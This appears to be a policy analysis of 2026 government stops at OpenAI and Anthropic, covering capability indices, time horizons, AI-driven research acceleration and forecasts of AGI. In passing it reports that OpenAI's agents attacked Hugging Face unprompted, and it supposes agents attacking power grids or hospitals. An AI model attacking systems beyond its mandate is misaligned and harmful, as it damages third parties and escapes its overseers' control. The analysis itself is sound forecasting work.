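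The channel could still reduce the risk of a violent response. If an American lab's agents attacked a Chinese power grid without anyone telling them to, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the US government was behind it, and a prompt explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. The two governments could also use the dialogue to agree on red lines, but neither said in its September announcement what kind of training or research it wanted the other to avoid.

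## How near to AGI the labs stood at each stop

No government outside the United States has stopped a frontier lab, so the only evidence of how close a lab can get to AGI comes from the American stops of 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic published a measurement of its capability on the day it stopped. The best substitute is the strongest model each had released by then, along with that model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), its time horizon, and whatever the lab or METR reported about AI's part in the research.

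The ECI values for June and July come from Epoch AI's early September list. Another Epoch AI page from later that month lists GPT-6 Astra at 167, and Globaia, which charts the index, puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The code figure for June comes from Anthropic, as quoted by METR researcher Kwa (2026).

| Stop | ECI of best public model (90% interval) | 50% time horizon | AI's part in research | Stronger models inside the lab |
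|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order, Anthropic | Fable 5: 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | About 16 hours for an early Mythos Preview, at the limit of METR's tasks | Eight times as much code merged per day as in 2021–2024 (self-reported) | No finished one publicly known |
| July–August pauses, OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 11.3 to over 270 hours for Sol; unreliable | Agents' success on 4–8 hour tasks between 13% (March) and 35% (October) (self-reported) | Astra |
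| September pause, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 167 | No reliable value | As above | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November delay, Anthropic | Fable 5.2: 174 | No reliable value | Models improving about twice as fast as in 2024–2025 (METR; range 1.3 to 3) | "Model 4" |

By these values, the best public model gained 11.5 points between June 9 and November 9, compared with about 6 at a rate of 15 points a year. The stops did not visibly slow the gains. But the comparison is shaky because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. The original GPT-4 scores 126 in the September list and 122 on Globaia's chart, so a few points of the rise may come from the recalculation.

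Fable 5's ECI may also be too low. When its safeguards blocked a harmless test question, evaluators had to count a failure or let the older Opus 4.8 answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks in one index, and that nobody outside Anthropic could test Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Opus 4.8 has an ECI of 157.7, so the June order set Anthropic's customers back nearly five points, or almost four months of progress, for 18 days.

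### How far ahead the unreleased models were

In August OpenAI already had Astra, which was about six points above anything it was selling. Six points is almost five months of progress at the usual rate, so the public reading for that stop badly understates what the company had.

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in the second half of the year: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Mythos 5.2, which went on sale in November, is a variant of Model 3. Mowshowitz says in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the early version METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. So when Anthropic told investors in October that it had delayed its next run, it already had a model at roughly the 174 level, and probably a better one.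 The June order came before Model 2 was finished, so the gap between the lab's public models and its real frontier was smaller then than in October, but the order did not restrict training.

The research figures are harder to interpret. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Kwa concludes from the code figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output by the second quarter. He assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his METR colleagues disagree.

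METR's later estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, is better evidence because it measures results. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic employees thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated their quick answers to Slack polls as very weak evidence.

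Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research without a stop. Anthropic said the models it had on July 15 had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2.

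### Was any of these models close to AGI?

Fable 5.2 has the best claim to being close to AGI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in black-hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access, calls the model "almost" AGI. His test is whether it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This test excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs.

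The remaining weakness is mostly in judgement. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in a biology exercise, such as citing papers only superficially related to the problem. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A model can also score high on the ECI while becoming less useful. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the index, but Mowshowitz found in *AI #197* that it had become worse in many practical ways, and he mostly kept using the older Opus 5.5.

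Anthropic's delay came just short of AGI by Mollick's definition, but far short of it by the Forecasting Research Institute's much stricter one. The definition in OpenAI's charter falls somewhere between the two, and none of these models has clearly met it.

### What each stop could have cost

Suppose a lab's time horizon doubles every four months and its ECI rises by 15 points a year. Compared with no stop, a stop of d days that halts all progress leaves its time horizon smaller by a factor of 2^(d/122) and its ECI lower by 15d/365 points.

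| Length | Example | Horizon smaller by a factor of | ECI points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause, by the longer count | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| 14 days | OpenAI's summer pause in RL training | 1.08 | 0.6 |
| 18 days | The June order | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Six weeks | Anthropic's delay | 1.27 | 1.7 |
| 90 days | Amodei's longest proposed waiting period | 1.67 | 3.7 |

A lab on course for a 16-hour horizon would reach only about 14.4 hours if it lost 18 days, or 12.6 hours if it lost six weeks. Current measurements are too imprecise to detect such losses. The interval around Fable 5's ECI is more than six points wide, so even the progress lost in a 90-day halt would fall within it.

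These are upper bounds because research never stopped completely. Anthropic probably lost almost no capability from the June order, since it took away access to two finished models. While OpenAI paused RL training, its researchers could still analyse earlier results and write code for the next run. For the same reason, Anthropic's delay actually set it back by only two or three days in Lifland's model, or about 0.1 ECI points.

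OpenAI's use of coding agents also suggests a quick recovery. OpenAI says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Part of that increase may be a rebound, because the pause on using models with tools covered part of September.

The bounds depend on the assumed rate of progress, 15 points a year. That rate fits recent public models, but Epoch AI found that the index rose only about half as fast before April 2024. Anthropic may now be moving much faster, because its in-house version of the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025. At that pace, six full weeks without progress would mean missing about 3.3 points of gains instead of 1.7.

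The table leaves out losses that a stop can cause and that continue after it ends. OpenAI abandoned one model in September, and its new monitoring makes its strongest models more expensive to run. OpenAI also reports that its researchers' documented effort on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and that the growth sped up after the Hugging Face incident. Some of that effort came from new staff and some from researchers who would otherwise have been making models more capable. If the shift lasts a year, it may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did.

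### When AGI might arrive

How much a delay matters depends on the time left. A six-week delay is about 9% of the time between Anthropic's announcement and March 2028, but about 0.5% of the time between the announcement and 2050. Serious forecasts include both dates, partly because the forecasts are about different things.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a model that can make further progress in deep learning and alignment. This is a company's goal, and an AI researcher is narrower than AGI. OpenAI's own success rates allow a rough check. The odds of an agent completing a task of four to eight hours rose about 3.6-fold from March to October. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would succeed on half of these tasks by about February 2027 and on more than 90% by March 2028. But a researcher also has to decide what is worth doing, and these tasks don't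 test that because they are already defined.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, has a faster timeline. In it, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, an AI that can do the coding work of a lab's best engineers faster, and cheaply enough for the lab to run many copies. Superintelligence follows within about a year. The project has since revised its dates. Zvi says METR's findings put Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, and that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data, because the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario predicted.

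In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. The weaker standard includes a Turing test, tests of language and mathematics, and an old video game. The stronger one requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners and to assemble a model car, among other things.

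The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey gives the latest dates for AGI. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. The institute's demanding definition explains some of the gap, since a system could automate AI research years before it outperformed professionals in every office occupation. It probably doesn't explain all of the gap, because Zvi and the median expert also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

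### The chance of a stop on the way

Forecasts of a government-imposed pause are much rarer, and none with a clear definition seems to be in wide use. No US authority is known to have ordered a frontier lab to stop training in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. That record is too short to estimate the chance of such an order precisely, since it is consistent, at the 95% level, with a monthly chance anywhere from almost zero to 6%.

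As an illustration, if the chance of an imposed stop is h each month and AGI is n months away, the chance of reaching AGI without one is (1 − h)^n.

| Monthly chance of a stop | AGI in 24 months | AGI in 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 55% |
| 2% | 62% | 30% |
| 5% | 29% | 5% |

A 2% monthly chance of an imposed stop is about 22% a year. At that rate, a lab that reached its goal in March 2028 would have about a 74% chance of avoiding a stop, while one that needed until 2050 would have less than a 1% chance. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away should therefore expect at least one imposed stop first, unless the monthly chance is very small. Most of these stops might be brief, though, and three 18-day stops would delay a lab by less than two months.

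The monthly chance of a forced stop probably won't stay constant. It could rise as models become more capable, because a stronger model can do more damage when its controls fail and more officials will have seen a warning by then. A law like the FRONTIER Act would also make a stop easier to order.

It could instead fall as governments come to depend on the labs, because a government that needs the labs' help to repair its systems has a strong reason to keep the labs running. In early December, US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and hacking. According to Mowshowitz, the government, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other technology companies also urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

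A lab is likely to get closer to AGI before it stops if the monthly chance of a stop rises over time than if it falls. Suppose AGI is 24 months away and the monthly chance is 1% in the first year and 3% in the second. The lab has about a 61% chance of reaching AGI without a stop, almost the same as with a steady 2%. But if a stop comes, the chance that it comes in the second year is 70%, compared with 44% at the steady rate and 20% if the monthly chance falls from 3% to 1%.

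The illustration also treats each month as independent and counts only stops that someone else imposes. A serious accident could raise the chance of a forced stop for every lab at once. A lab might also stop itself, and Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### An incident or a quiet acceleration

A visible incident is the most plausible reason a government would stop a lab before AGI. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release, once officials believed they had seen a specific danger. Members of Congress introduced two bills within two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If agents had shut down a hospital or part of a power grid, officials would have faced far more pressure to act, and a judge would have been less inclined to interfere.

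Legal processes have been much slower. Almost five months after the Hugging Face attack, neither bill had passed and the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings. At the rates assumed above, models gain six ECI points in five months and their time horizon more than doubles. Anthropic finished training at least two new models in that time.

An acceleration of research would be harder for officials to catch because it need not injure anyone. METR's judgement that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold became public on November 5, nearly four months later. METR also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though Infobae notes that METR was not confident about this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organizations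 are very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. An official would find it difficult to defend an order to pause based on such uncertain evidence.

Officials may still have time to respond before the labs reach AGI. The evidence of acceleration comes mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check, and RL is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise. If judgement improves more slowly than coding, officials have more time than Zvi's extrapolation implies. They may also learn of problems sooner, now that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit outside evaluators.

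An incident is therefore more likely than a measurement to make a government act before AGI, but the resulting stop might be too short to matter much. A stop would have to halt all of a lab's progress for four months to set it back by one doubling of its time horizon. The longest actual stop in the table is Anthropic's six-week delay, and the company's other research has continued during it.
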